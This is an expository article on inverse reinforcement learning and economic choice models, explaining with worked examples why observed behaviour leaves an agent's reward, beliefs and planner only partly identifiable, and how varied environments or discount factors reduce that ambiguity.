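# What behaviour can and cannot reveal about an agent's goals and beliefs

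## The problem of reading goals and beliefs from actions

Researchers in economics, psychology and machine learning all face the problem of inferring what an agent wants and believes from what it does. An agent here is anything that makes choices, such as a shopper, a mouse in a maze or a computer program. An observer can see an agent's actions but not the goals and beliefs that cause them, and different goals and beliefs can cause the same action.

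Suppose a robot always takes the left of two corridors at a particular junction. It may want something in the left-hand room. It may care equally about both rooms but believe that an obstacle blocks the right-hand corridor. Or it may turn left at every junction out of habit, whatever lies beyond. Someone who watches only this junction will see the same behaviour in all three cases, however long they watch.

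More observation helps with some gaps in knowledge. If the robot went left on most visits but not all, ten visits would give a rough idea of how often it did, and ten thousand would give a good one. But an observer who knew the exact frequency would still not know the reason for it, and more visits would not help. Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if unlimited data would fix it uniquely, which requires that different values of the quantity always produce different data. Two explanations that predict exactly the same data are *observationally equivalent*. For example, an observer who only ever learns the sum of two numbers can identify the sum but not the numbers themselves, because different pairs can have the same sum.

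"Unlimited data" means unlimited data of the same kind. Moving the robot to another building would produce a new kind of data, which might distinguish between explanations that no amount of watching at the old junction could. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) distinguish between ambiguity that further environments can remove and ambiguity that would remain after every experiment.

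### States, actions and values

Most of the formal work uses the *Markov decision process*, a model of an agent that acts step by step in a world that responds partly by chance. At each step the world is in some state $s$ and the agent picks an action $a$. The transition probability $p(s'\mid s,a)$ is the chance that the next state is $s'$. It depends only on the current state and action, which is what "Markov" refers to.

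The *reward* $r(s,a)$ is a number for each state and action that represents what the agent wants. A *discount factor* $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less by giving a reward $t$ steps away the weight $\gamma^t$. With $\gamma=0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. The agent's *policy* $\pi(a\mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Observing behaviour can reveal at most the policy, since someone who knows the policy knows how likely every choice is.

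Two further quantities link reward to policy. The value $V(s)$ of a state is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect from that state onwards. The value $Q(s,a)$ of an action is what the agent can expect if it takes that action now and then carries on as usual:

$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s').$$

A perfect maximiser takes whichever action has the highest $Q$, so $V(s)=\max_a Q(s,a)$. Together the two equations determine $V$ and $Q$ once the reward, the transition probabilities and the discount factor are given.

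Real agents do not behave so cleanly. People in what looks like the same situation choose differently, and a model that allows only the best action gives every other choice a probability of zero, so a single exception refutes it. The commonest repair is *softmax choice*:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\exp\big(Q(s,a)/T\big)}{\sum_{a'}\exp\big(Q(s,a')/T\big)}.$$

Every action now has some chance, and better actions have a larger one. The *temperature* $T$ sets how much larger. Suppose going left is worth 2 units more than going right. At $T=1$ the robot goes left 88% of the time, at $T=0.5$ it does so 98% of the time, and at $T=10$ only 55%, which is close to tossing a coin. (Some papers multiply $Q$ by a parameter $\beta$ instead of dividing it by $T$, and call $\beta$ the temperature, so a high value there means less noise.)

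The transition probabilities above describe how the world works, but an agent can only choose based on how it thinks the world works. Its *belief* is its own set of probabilities, $\hat p(s'\mid s,a)$, which may differ from the true ones. To predict what the robot will choose, we replace $p$ with $\hat p$ in the equation for $Q$. The true $p$ still determines where the robot ends up.

### Goal, belief and planner

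A policy comes from a goal (the reward), a belief, and a *planner*, the rule that turns the goal and belief into action. The planner includes the discount factor, the temperature, and any habits or mistakes the agent has.

The robot example shows how freely a change in one of the three can offset a change in another. Suppose the robot now goes left on 88% of its visits. It gets a reward if it reaches a room and nothing if the corridor is blocked, and the trip is short enough to ignore discounting.

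| Explanation | Reward (left, right) | Believed chance that the corridor is open (left, right) | Planner | Chance of going left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It prefers the left room | 3, 1 | 1, 1 | softmax, $T=1$ | 88% |
| It doubts that the right corridor is open | 3, 3 | 1, 1/3 | softmax, $T=1$ | 88% |
| It has a habit of turning left | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | softmax, $T=1$, after adding 2 to the value of any left turn | 88% |
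| It has a stronger preference and chooses more carelessly | 6, 2 | 1, 1 | softmax, $T=2$ | 88% |

The rows are observationally equivalent because each fully accounts for the behaviour. An observer can infer the rewards, the beliefs or the habit from the 88% only by assuming the other two. Someone who assumes that the robot knows both corridors are open and follows plain softmax at $T=1$ can conclude that the left room is worth 2 units more than the right. Someone who assumes equal rewards of 3, an open left corridor and the same planner can conclude that the robot believes the right corridor has a one in three chance of being open. Someone who is sure of both the rewards and the beliefs can measure the habit. Even these assumptions may not be enough, because the first observer learns that the rewards differ by 2 but not that they are 3 and 1. Adding any constant to both rewards would fit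 the behaviour equally well.

The policy is enough to predict what the robot will do at this junction, without any explanation of why. But the rows make different predictions when something changes. If the contents of the two rooms are swapped and the robot knows it, the first and last rows predict that its preference will send it right 88% of the time, while the other two predict no change. If the robot is shown that the right corridor is open, only the second row predicts a change, with the robot splitting its visits evenly. Predicting behaviour after such changes is much of the reason for wanting to know the goal. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) notes that even a slight change in the environment is likely to make a learned policy useless, whereas the reward carries over. An economist who wants to predict the effect of a tax cut that no government has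 tried is in the same position.

Counting unknowns gives an idea of the gap in larger problems. With ten states and four actions, a policy contains 30 free numbers (three per state, since the four probabilities must add up to one). The reward contains 40 and the belief another 360, not counting any unknowns in the planner. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the economic and machine-learning work on this problem, similarly compare unknowns with observable quantities and conclude that the unknowns cannot be uniquely determined without further restrictions.

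Researchers choose which restrictions to impose according to what they want to learn. Economists who want to infer preferences often assume *rational expectations*, which means that the agent's beliefs match the true probabilities. This fixes $\hat p$, but Rawat and Rust call it a strong assumption. Researchers can also assume the goals and infer the beliefs. In a study of professional tennis that Rawat and Rust describe, the researchers assumed that a server gets 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, which seems reasonable for professionals, and inferred what servers must believe about the effect of serving to one side or the other. The study attributes the players' imperfect serving to distorted beliefs, but a reader who thinks they had correct beliefs and planned badly would need evidence other than the serves. Judgements about planning also rest on assumptions. If a chess player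 passes up a checkmate in one move, we can call it a blunder only by assuming that she was trying to win, and she may have been letting her six-year-old son win.

Of the three assumptions, the one about the planner is the hardest to defend for humans. Skalse and Abate (2024) call it the behavioural model in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and observe that a full account of how human preferences produce behaviour would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science and behavioural psychology. Most methods assume some version of "does the best thing, with noise". Learning the planner from the same behaviour as the goal does not easily solve the problem, because Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved that this approach always admits degenerate solutions, even with a preference for simple explanations.

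Once the belief and the planner are fixed, a function $f$ maps each reward to the policy of an agent with that reward. The observer sees $f(R^*)$, where $R^*$ is the true reward, so any method can at best find some $R$ with $f(R)=f(R^*)$. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) states that a method based on $f$ cannot distinguish two rewards if $f$ maps both to the same policy. The remaining ambiguity is therefore determined by the behavioural model and the environment, and a better algorithm will not reduce it.

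### Where the problem comes from

In "Truth and Probability" (1926), the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed to measure a person's beliefs and desires from their preferences among gambles. He first looked for a proposition whose truth the person did not care about for its own sake, and on which they would as soon bet one way as the other. Such a proposition works like a fair coin, and Ramsey could use it to compare differences in value between outcomes. He could then work out the person's other degrees of belief from the odds they would accept. The statistician Leonard Savage gave this approach its standard form in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He showed that anyone whose preferences satisfy his axioms chooses as if maximising expected utility under a single set of probabilities. Those probabilities are unique only if a prize is worth the same whatever state the world is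 in, and choices cannot confirm that assumption. Ramsey and Savage could hope to infer belief and desire together from choice because they assumed in advance that their agents maximise expected value and make no mistakes.

Economists later studied the question using data on decisions made over time. In a 1987 study, John Rust modelled when a bus company's maintenance manager replaced engines, extending Daniel McFadden's earlier models of one-off choices. The study became a founding work of *dynamic discrete choice*, the estimation of preferences from sequences of decisions.

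Machine learning researchers came to the problem separately, when Stuart Russell posed it in 1998 under the name *inverse reinforcement learning*. Reinforcement learning trains an agent to earn a given reward, and the inverse problem is to infer the reward from the agent's behaviour. According to an overview on the forum LessWrong, Russell was motivated partly by the fact that humans and animals have no directly visible reward function, and partly by the idea that a machine that learns a task from a demonstrator might benefit from learning the demonstrator's reward first. *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) credits his original paper with the observation that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not determine the reward.

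Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, then worked out which rewards are compatible with a given policy, for an agent that makes no mistakes. Let the reward depend only on the state, and collect the rewards in a vector $R$. Let $P_\pi$ be the matrix of transition probabilities under the observed policy, and $P_a$ the matrix for an agent that always takes action $a$. The policy is optimal exactly when, for every action $a$,

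$$(P_\pi-P_a)(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R\ \ge\ 0.$$

The product $(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$ is the list of state values $V$ under the observed policy, so the condition requires that, in every state, the observed action lead on average to states at least as good as any other action would. For the robot that always goes left between two open corridors, this means only that the left room is worth at least as much as the right, so any pair of values in that order satisfies the condition.

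Assigning zero reward to both rooms also explains the robot's behaviour, because every policy is then optimal. Amin and Singh point out that no series of experiments can exclude this explanation. Ng and Russell used rules of thumb to choose among the possible rewards, preferring those under which the observed policy does much better than the alternatives. This preference may be sensible, but it does not come from the data. The range of rewards that fit the behaviour also depends on how the agent plans. If the robot uses softmax choice, zero rewards would make it go left half the time, so going left 88% of the time rules them out.

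Rawat and Rust show that the two disciplines, starting from different stories, arrived at the same equations. In the economists' story the agent never chooses at random. Each action carries a small extra payoff that the agent sees and the observer does not, and the agent takes the best action with the extras included. If the extras follow a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution, then the choices look to the observer exactly like softmax. In the version that now prevails in machine learning, there are no hidden payoffs. The agent really does randomise, because its objective includes a bonus for unpredictability: $T$ times the entropy of its policy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its choices. The best policy for that objective is again softmax, and in both stories the value of a state is

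$$V(s)=T\log\sum_a\exp\big(Q(s,a)/T\big),$$

which approaches the ordinary maximum as $T$ goes to zero.

The convergence lets each field borrow the other's methods, but it also illustrates the problem both fields study. No record of choices can distinguish an agent with hidden payoffs from one that likes to be unpredictable. A third reading, which Rawat and Rust trace to work by Ramachandran and Amir in 2007, is that the randomness is error. In this reading $Q$ is calculated with the ordinary maximum, so the predictions can differ from those of the other two over a long sequence of decisions, but they are the same for a single choice like the robot's. When the robot goes right, as it does on 12% of its visits, it is getting what it most wants under the economists' reading but making a mistake under the third.

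## Why choices reveal differences in value and not levels

Even if an observer knows an agent's beliefs and its planner, the agent's behaviour does not determine its reward.

### A single choice

Take an agent that chooses repeatedly between two options, A and B, where no choice affects any later one. It picks A 73% of the time and B 27% of the time, and the observer knows that it uses softmax choice at temperature $T=1$. Dividing one softmax probability by the other removes the shared denominator, and taking logarithms then gives the difference in value:

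$$Q(A)-Q(B)=T\log\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)}=1\times\log\frac{0.73}{0.27}\approx 1.$$

So A is worth about 1 unit more than B. Their values could be 1 and 0, 101 and 100, or 0 and −1. If zero means the agent is indifferent to an option, the first agent wants A, the second strongly wants both, and the third wants to avoid B. All three pick A 73% of the time, so more data would not show which pair of values is right.

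The same holds for any number of options. Add a constant $c$ to every value, and the softmax formula becomes

$$\frac{\exp\big((Q(a)+c)/T\big)}{\sum_{a'}\exp\big((Q(a')+c)/T\big)}=\frac{e^{c/T}\exp\big(Q(a)/T\big)}{e^{c/T}\sum_{a'}\exp\big(Q(a')/T\big)}=\pi(a).$$

Adding $c$ to every value multiplies the numerator and every term in the denominator by $e^{c/T}$, so the factor cancels and the probabilities stay the same. No other change to the values leaves the probabilities the same, because two sets of values that give the same probabilities must have the same differences between options, and so can differ only by a constant.

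If the observer does not know the temperature, the scale of the values is also unknown. The observer can then infer from the 73% only that the difference in value divided by $T$ is about 1, so the difference could be 1 at $T=1$ or 10 at $T=10$. With a third option, the observer can compare differences. If the agent picks A 2.7 times as often as B, and B 2.7 times as often as C, then the difference in value between A and B equals the difference between B and C, whatever the temperature. The observer can therefore compare the sizes of one agent's preferences, but comparing them with another agent's would require knowing how the two temperatures relate.

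### One free number for every state

Most choices affect later ones, so $Q$ includes future rewards. Adding $c$ to every reward in a long sequence of decisions adds $c+\gamma c+\gamma^2c+\dots=c/(1-\gamma)$ to every $Q$. With a discount factor of 0.9 and $c=1$, every $Q$ rises by 10. The rise is the same for every action, so it cancels as before, unless the agent can end the sequence early and collect the constant fewer times.

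Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, works out a version of this for the economists' model with hidden payoffs. If the hidden payoffs average 1 instead of 0, and the discount factor is 0.9, every $Q$ rises by 9 and the policy stays the same. The rise is 9 rather than 10 because $Q$ leaves out the current action's hidden payoff. So no record of choices can show whether the hidden payoffs are positive or negative on average.

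Over a sequence of choices, though, the observer is missing much more than a constant. $Q$ is the sum of the immediate reward and the value of what comes later, and choices reveal only differences in that sum. Consider a woman who goes running on 73% of mornings and otherwise stays in bed. At $T=1$, running must be worth about 1 unit more to her in total than staying in bed. She may enjoy running and expect no later benefit, or she may hate running and want to be fit. She would run equally often in either case, even though the rewards are quite different.

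Cao and colleagues worked out exactly how much freedom this leaves for an agent with softmax choice. The derivation starts from the softmax agent's value function, $V(s)=T\log\sum_a\exp(Q(s,a)/T)$. It follows that the denominator of the softmax formula equals $\exp(V(s)/T)$, so

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\exp\big((Q(s,a)-V(s))/T\big),\qquad\text{or}\qquad T\log\pi(a\mid s)=Q(s,a)-V(s).$$

Replacing $Q$ with its definition and rearranging gives

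$$r(s,a)=T\log\pi(a\mid s)+V(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s').$$

Any reward that produces the policy $\pi$ must satisfy this equation, where $V$ is the value function for that reward. The observer knows everything on the right-hand side except $V$.

It turns out that any function will do in place of $V$. Pick a number $v(s)$ for each state, however wild, and use the formula to calculate a reward:

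$$r(s,a)=T\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s').$$

To check that an agent with this reward follows $\pi$, suppose first that its value function is $v$. Then $Q(s,a)$ is the reward plus $\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')$, which comes to $T\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)$. The value of the state is then

$$T\log\sum_a\exp\big(\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)/T\big)=v(s)+T\log\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)=v(s),$$

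because the probabilities add up to one. So $v$ satisfies the equations for a value function.

No other function satisfies them. Suppose two did, and the largest gap between them in any state was $\Delta$. Future values enter $Q$ multiplied by $\gamma$, so the two versions of $Q$ would differ by at most $\gamma\Delta$. Kang shows that taking the logarithm of a sum of exponentials cannot enlarge a gap, so the two value functions would also differ by at most $\gamma\Delta$. Since $\gamma$ is less than 1, $\Delta$ must be zero. The agent's value function is therefore $v$. In any state, $v(s)$ is the same for all actions, so it cancels from the softmax formula and leaves $\pi$.

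The rewards that fit the policy are exactly those of the form above, one for each choice of $v$. Cao and colleagues confirm the size of this family by counting. In the earlier case of ten states and four actions, 40 − 30 leaves ten free numbers, one for each state. Adding the same constant to every reward is the special case where $v$ is the same number $k$ in every state, so that the last two terms come to $(1-\gamma)k$ for every action. Any other choice of $v$ shifts some rewards more than others.

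Setting $v$ to zero everywhere gives the reward $T\log\pi(a\mid s)$. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this reward myopic, because an agent with it values every state equally, so only the immediate reward affects its choices. Every softmax policy can be explained this way. The runner, for example, may run because she likes running for its own sake. Cao and colleagues point out that many methods of inverse reinforcement learning tacitly assume a myopic agent. This is a large assumption to make about people, who often put up with things for the sake of what follows.

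Kang treats a 2002 theorem by the economists Magnac and Thesmar as the classical result for dynamic discrete choice. Cao and colleagues describe it as similar to their own later theorem, but with a different source of randomness in the choices.

### Potential shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell had already introduced the part of the formula that depends on $v$ to reinforcement learning in 1999, for a practical purpose. People who train agents often add bonuses to the reward to speed up learning, such as a bonus each time a robot gets closer to its charger. A badly chosen bonus changes what the robot should do. If the robot earns 1 for each step towards the charger and loses nothing for stepping away, it can collect a lot of reward by walking back and forth.

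*Potential shaping* avoids this. The designer gives each state a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for each step from $s$ to $s'$. The robot now gains when it enters a state of high potential and pays when it leaves. Along a path $s_0,s_1,s_2,\dots$ the additions come to

$$\big[\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\big]+\gamma\big[\gamma\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)\big]+\gamma^2\big[\gamma\Phi(s_3)-\Phi(s_2)\big]+\dots=-\Phi(s_0).$$

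Every potential after the first is added once and subtracted once, so these terms cancel. The remaining term depends only on where the path starts, which the robot cannot change.

A designer can therefore add shaping safely, but for the same reason an observer cannot tell whether it is there. Cao and colleagues' formula is potential shaping with $\Phi=-v$, applied to the reward $T\log\pi(a\mid s)$. The formula averages $v$ over the possible next states because the agent chooses before it knows which one it will reach.

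Ng, Harada and Russell showed that shaping never changes which policies are optimal, whatever the environment. But if an agent always takes the best action, a reward can be compatible with its policy in one particular environment and still differ from the true reward by more than shaping. Cao and colleagues show that for softmax agents, every compatible reward differs from the true one only by shaping. They assume an agent that values unpredictability, which behaves like one with hidden payoffs. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, find the same ambiguity when the randomness is error, so an observer can know how much of the reward cannot be recovered from behaviour without knowing which of these explains the randomness.

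Very different rewards can explain the same choices. In a small example, an agent has two states, 1 and 2, and in each it can stay or move to the other. The discount factor is 0.9 and the temperature is 1. The observer finds that the agent stays or moves with equal probability in both states. One explanation is that the agent wants nothing and all its rewards are zero.

For another explanation, take $v(1)=0$ and $v(2)=10$. The formula gives rewards of −0.69 for staying in state 1, −9.69 for moving to state 2, 0.31 for staying there and 9.31 for leaving. The logarithm of one half, −0.69, appears in all four. Adding 0.69 to each reward does not affect the policy and gives rounder numbers:

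| State | Action | Reward | Discounted value of the next state | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | stay | 0 | 0.9 × 0 = 0 | 0 |
| 1 | move to 2 | −9 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 0 |
| 2 | stay | 1 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 10 |
| 2 | move to 1 | 10 | 0.9 × 0 = 0 | 10 |

(If the agent also gets a bonus for unpredictability, the bonuses add the same 6.93 to the value of both states and make no difference.)

All of this agent's options are equally good, although it seems to strongly dislike entering state 2 and strongly like leaving it. From state 1, it can stay forever and get 0. It can enter state 2 for a reward of $-9$ and then stay, receiving 1 at every step, which is worth 10 on arrival and 9 now, so the total is again 0. Or it can enter and leave at once, for $-9+0.9\times10=0$. Every path from state 2 is likewise worth 10. Since neither action is better, the agent tosses a coin, just like the agent that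 wants nothing. The two would behave differently if the environment changed. For example, if attempts to leave state 1 began to fail half the time, the agent that wants nothing would keep tossing its coin, while this one would almost stop trying to leave.

The observer can therefore recover only differences in $Q$ between actions available in the same state. Behaviour does not reveal even the difference in immediate reward between staying and moving, which in state 1 is 9 for one agent and 0 for the other, because some choice of $v$ can cancel its effect.

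### Agents that never make mistakes

A perfect agent reveals less about its values than a noisy one, even though none of its choices are accidents. If it always takes action $a^*$ in state $s$, the observer learns that $Q(s,a^*)\ge Q(s,a)$ for every other action $a$, but not how large the difference is.

Skalse and colleagues give the exact condition for two rewards to have the same best actions. For a reward on states and actions, it amounts to saying that the rewards that fit are those of the form

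$$r(s,a)=v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')-d(s,a),$$

where $d(s,a)$ is zero for the best actions and can be any positive number for the rest. This is the softmax formula with $-d(s,a)$ in place of $T\log\pi(a\mid s)$. In both cases the term measures how far an action falls short of the value of the state. With a softmax agent the observer can calculate the shortfall from the policy. With a perfect agent the observer knows only that it is positive. In the case of ten states and four actions, with one best action in each state, there are ten free values of $v$ and 30 free shortfalls, as many as there are numbers in the reward. So the behaviour rules out some combinations of rewards but does not fix a single number or difference.

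This condition rests on the assumption that the agent sometimes takes each of the best actions, so any action it never takes must be worse. An observer who cannot assume this must allow $d(s,a)$ to be zero for unused actions too. Then $v$ and $d$ can both be zero everywhere, which gives an all-zero reward that fits anything done by an agent assumed to be perfect. Any other constant reward fits equally well.

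A softmax agent reveals how much it prefers one action to another because it makes a mistake less often when the mistake would lose more value. Suppose instead that an agent takes the best action 90% of the time and another at random 10% of the time, whatever is at stake. Its choices reveal which action is best and how often it makes mistakes, but not how much it prefers the best action to the others. Skalse and colleagues warn that this extra information about strength of preference depends heavily on the precise form of the noise. The observer who infers that the left room is worth 2 units more is assuming how mistakes depend on stakes, and the choices at one junction cannot test that assumption.

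To measure the size of a difference in value, the observer also needs the agent's choices to be noisy enough. With a difference of 2 and a temperature of 0.1, the agent picks the worse of two options about once in 500 million choices. In theory the observer can still calculate the difference from the frequencies, but in any realistic record the agent will appear to always pick the better option, and the observer will learn only which option has the higher value.

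### Which data leave the least open

Besides observing someone's actions, researchers can gather evidence of what that person wants by asking which of two courses of events they prefer, or by having them score a whole performance. Skalse and colleagues compared such sources of evidence, assuming unlimited data from a single environment. They count one source as no more ambiguous than another if any two rewards that give the same data from the first also give the same data from the second. So if researchers can calculate the second source's data from the first's, the second is at least as ambiguous.

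Another kind of ambiguity arises when the reward depends on the state that follows, and not only on the current state and action. Suppose pressing a button gives a reward of 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. An agent will press it exactly as often as a button that gives 5 either way, since the average is the same. An observer could use the agent's actions to distinguish the two rewards only by swapping the coin for a biased one.

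The table lists five sources from least to most ambiguous, assuming the agent can reach every state. A path is a complete sequence of events from a starting state onwards, and a fragment is any finite stretch of events. "Noisy" comparisons follow the softmax rule with a known temperature.

| Data | Changes to the reward that leave the data the same |
|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | none, for steps that can occur |
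| Exact total reward of each path | potential shaping with zero potential at every starting state |
| Noisy comparisons of paths | potential shaping with equal potential at every starting state |
| Softmax policy | potential shaping with any potential, and moving reward between possible next states while keeping the average |
| Optimal policy | all of these, and any change in how far the other actions fall short |

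Choices reveal only differences in reward, and the first row leaves no constant open only because it assumes a zero point. A fragment may contain no steps, in which case its total reward is zero by definition. Suppose a person at $T=1$ prefers a certain step to this empty fragment 73% of the time. The difference in reward is 1, so the reward for the step is 1. This calculation works only if the person also treats "nothing happens" as worth exactly zero. The observer has in effect assumed a neutral reference, and would need a separate argument to show that any option deserves that role.

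Comparisons without noise do not fit into this sequence, because they give only an order and so are not necessarily better evidence than noisy ones. In some environments, any change to the rewards that keeps their order and keeps zero at zero leaves the answers the same. The same answers would then fit rewards of 1 and 2 or rewards of 1 and 100. An agent might have to choose between the smaller reward for certain and an even chance of the larger reward or nothing. With rewards of 1 and 2, it has no reason to prefer either option, but with rewards of 1 and 100, it should gamble. So someone who knows the entire order may still not know the best policy.

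In other environments the order reveals more. Skalse and colleagues give an example with a single state and two actions, whose rewards are 1 and $1+\gamma$. At a discount factor of 0.9, taking the second action once earns 1.9, the same as the discounted total for taking the first action twice. A person who makes no mistakes will therefore report a tie between these options. Changing the rewards would break the tie unless both changed in the same proportion, so the order leaves only the scale of the rewards undetermined.

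Choices between lotteries over paths also leave the scale open, as John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed for lotteries in general in the 1940s. These choices can show whether one starting state has a higher potential than another, which a softmax policy cannot. The policy does fix the scale, though, if the observer knows the temperature. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two sources always reduces the ambiguity when each reveals something the other doesn't, so an observer with both kinds of data could settle both points. They add that most sources have similar kinds of ambiguity in a fixed environment, which limits how much researchers can gain by combining them.

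Much of the ambiguity is harmless for some purposes. For each of the table's five rows, any reward that fits the data is good enough to find an optimal policy for the same environment. An optimal policy reveals so little about the reward that almost any other source of data is enough to work out the policy. An engineer who wants a machine to do a job well in the place where people demonstrated it can ignore the free potentials, but they matter to a psychologist who wants to know whether the runner enjoys running.

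All these results assume a finite list of states and actions. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extend the result to states and actions that vary continuously, such as a car's position and the angle of its steering wheel, for softmax agents that act for a fixed number of steps. They show that two rewards produce the same probabilities for every course of events exactly when they differ by potential shaping, apart from changes that affect only events of probability zero. For example, a huge reward for a single exact steering angle would not affect the driving, because the driver would hit that angle with probability zero.

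They also consider rewards that are weighted sums of a few known features, which is how engineers often write them. This restriction removes the ambiguity in some cases but not all. Suppose a delivery robot's reward is one weight times the number of parcels it picks up plus another times the number it puts down, and it always finishes with none on board. The two numbers are then equal on every path, so behaviour depends only on the sum of the weights. A robot that wants to pick parcels up acts exactly like one that wants to put them down. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the combinations of weights that behaviour cannot reveal are the same whatever the true weights are, so a researcher can work them out before collecting any data. For the combinations that behaviour does reveal, they show that doubling the number of demonstrations halves the squared error of the estimate. For the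 others, more demonstrations of the same kind make no difference.

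## What more observation removes, and when the leftover constant matters

Watching an agent under different conditions can reveal things about its reward that watching it for longer cannot. The woman who runs on 73% of mornings might have a twin sister with the same likes and dislikes who cares less about the future. The twin will run just as often if the sisters run because they enjoy it, but less often if they dislike running and do it to be fit. Because the twin gives less weight to the later benefit, an observer who sees both sisters can start to separate that benefit from the immediate reward.

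### Two discount factors

Cao and colleagues proved that a comparison of this kind can remove all of the state-by-state freedom and leave a single constant. Let two softmax agents have the same reward but different discount factors, different transition probabilities, or both. Each has its own value function, $v_1$ or $v_2$, but the formula for the reward must give the same answer for both:

$$T\log\pi_1(a\mid s)+v_1(s)-\gamma_1\sum_{s'}p_1(s'\mid s,a)\,v_1(s')=T\log\pi_2(a\mid s)+v_2(s)-\gamma_2\sum_{s'}p_2(s'\mid s,a)\,v_2(s').$$

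The observer knows everything here except $v_1$ and $v_2$. There is one equation for each state-action pair and two unknowns for each state, so ten states and four actions give 40 equations in 20 unknowns.

With two states and two actions, we can solve the equations by hand. The earlier agent chose each action half the time at a discount factor of 0.9, although it strongly disliked entering state 2 and strongly liked leaving it. With the same rewards and a discount factor of 0.5, it stays 98% of the time when in state 1 and leaves 98% of the time when in state 2. An agent that wants nothing would still choose each action half the time, so we can tell the two agents apart by observing them at the second discount factor.

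An observer who does not know the rewards can now calculate them. Here $v$ stands for the values at 0.9 and $w$ for the values at 0.5. The logarithm of one half is −0.69, and the logarithms of the more exact probabilities 0.982 and 0.018 are −0.02 and −4.02.

| State | Action | Reward, from behaviour at 0.9 | Reward, from behaviour at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | stay | −0.69 + 0.1v(1) | −0.02 + 0.5w(1) |
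| 1 | move to 2 | −0.69 + v(1) − 0.9v(2) | −4.02 + w(1) − 0.5w(2) |
| 2 | stay | −0.69 + 0.1v(2) | −4.02 + 0.5w(2) |
| 2 | move to 1 | −0.69 + v(2) − 0.9v(1) | −0.02 + w(2) − 0.5w(1) |

The two expressions in each row must be equal. Let $D=v(2)-v(1)$ and $D'=w(2)-w(1)$. Subtracting the first row from the third gives $0.1D=0.5D'-4$, and subtracting the second from the first gives $0.9D=0.5D'+4$. So $0.8D=8$, and $D=10$. Putting $v(2)=v(1)+10$ back into the table gives rewards of $c$, $c-9$, $c+1$ and $c+10$, where $c=-0.69+0.1v(1)$. These are the agent's true rewards of 0, −9, 1 and 10, plus an unknown constant. The fourth row follows from the other three, so the equations don't determine $c$.

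The calculation requires the right discount factors. If the observer believes that the second one is 0.7, the same steps give $D=20$, and entering state 2 appears to be 18 worse than staying in state 1 instead of 9 worse. All four equations still balance, so the observer gets no warning. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) proves that wrongly specified discount factors can exclude the true reward from the set that fits. In its experiments, though, a large enough number of experts left only a small range of discount factors under which any reward fitted at all. (An "expert" in this literature is just an agent whose behaviour the observer studies.)

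The discount factors also need to be far enough apart. With a discount factor of 0.89 instead of 0.5, the agent would stay in state 1 on 52.5% of occasions, and the observer would need to see about 1,600 occasions for the difference from 50% to reach two standard errors. Cao and colleagues warn that the equations must be well conditioned, meaning that small errors in the measured policies must not produce large errors in the reward.

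### How different the environments must be

A change to the reward escapes the observer only if it is potential shaping in both environments at once. Cao and colleagues call a pair of environments *value-distinguishing* if, whenever two functions $w_1$ and $w_2$ satisfy

$$w_1(s)-\gamma_1\sum_{s'}p_1(s'\mid s,a)\,w_1(s')=w_2(s)-\gamma_2\sum_{s'}p_2(s'\mid s,a)\,w_2(s')\quad\text{for all }s\text{ and }a,$$

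at least one of them is constant. In that case, either no reward fits both agents or the reward that fits is unique up to a constant. The first possibility is useful, because it can reveal that the agents do not share a reward after all. For people this is a real concern, since even twins differ in their tastes.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the condition into a test that a computer can run. For each action $a$, the test places $I-\gamma_1P^1_a$ beside $I-\gamma_2P^2_a$, where $P^1_a$ and $P^2_a$ are the matrices of transition probabilities in the two environments. It then stacks the results for all actions into one matrix, whose rank is the number of independent equations. The observer can recover the reward up to a constant exactly when this rank is one less than twice the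 number of states. In 100 random trials with 18 states and five actions, the rank was always 35, as required.

Less artificial environments can pass too. Rolland and colleagues simulated two experts with the same discount factor on a grid of 100 squares, where one faced a 40% chance of a random step and the other 20%. They recovered the reward up to a constant from the experts' behaviour. They also recovered it from two experts with different discount factors on the same grid. They suggest that an observer could instead use a single agent whose environment changes over time, provided that its reward stays the same and it adapts to the changes. The observer would then not need to find two agents with the same reward.

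If only the discount factor varies, the condition simplifies to requiring that only constant functions of the state have the same expected value at the next step whichever action the agent takes. This fails if the agent has no influence over some part of the state, such as the weather. Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of experts can then identify the reward, even if each lives in a different climate. The agent's actions don't change the weather, so a bonus or penalty for sunny days never affects its choices.

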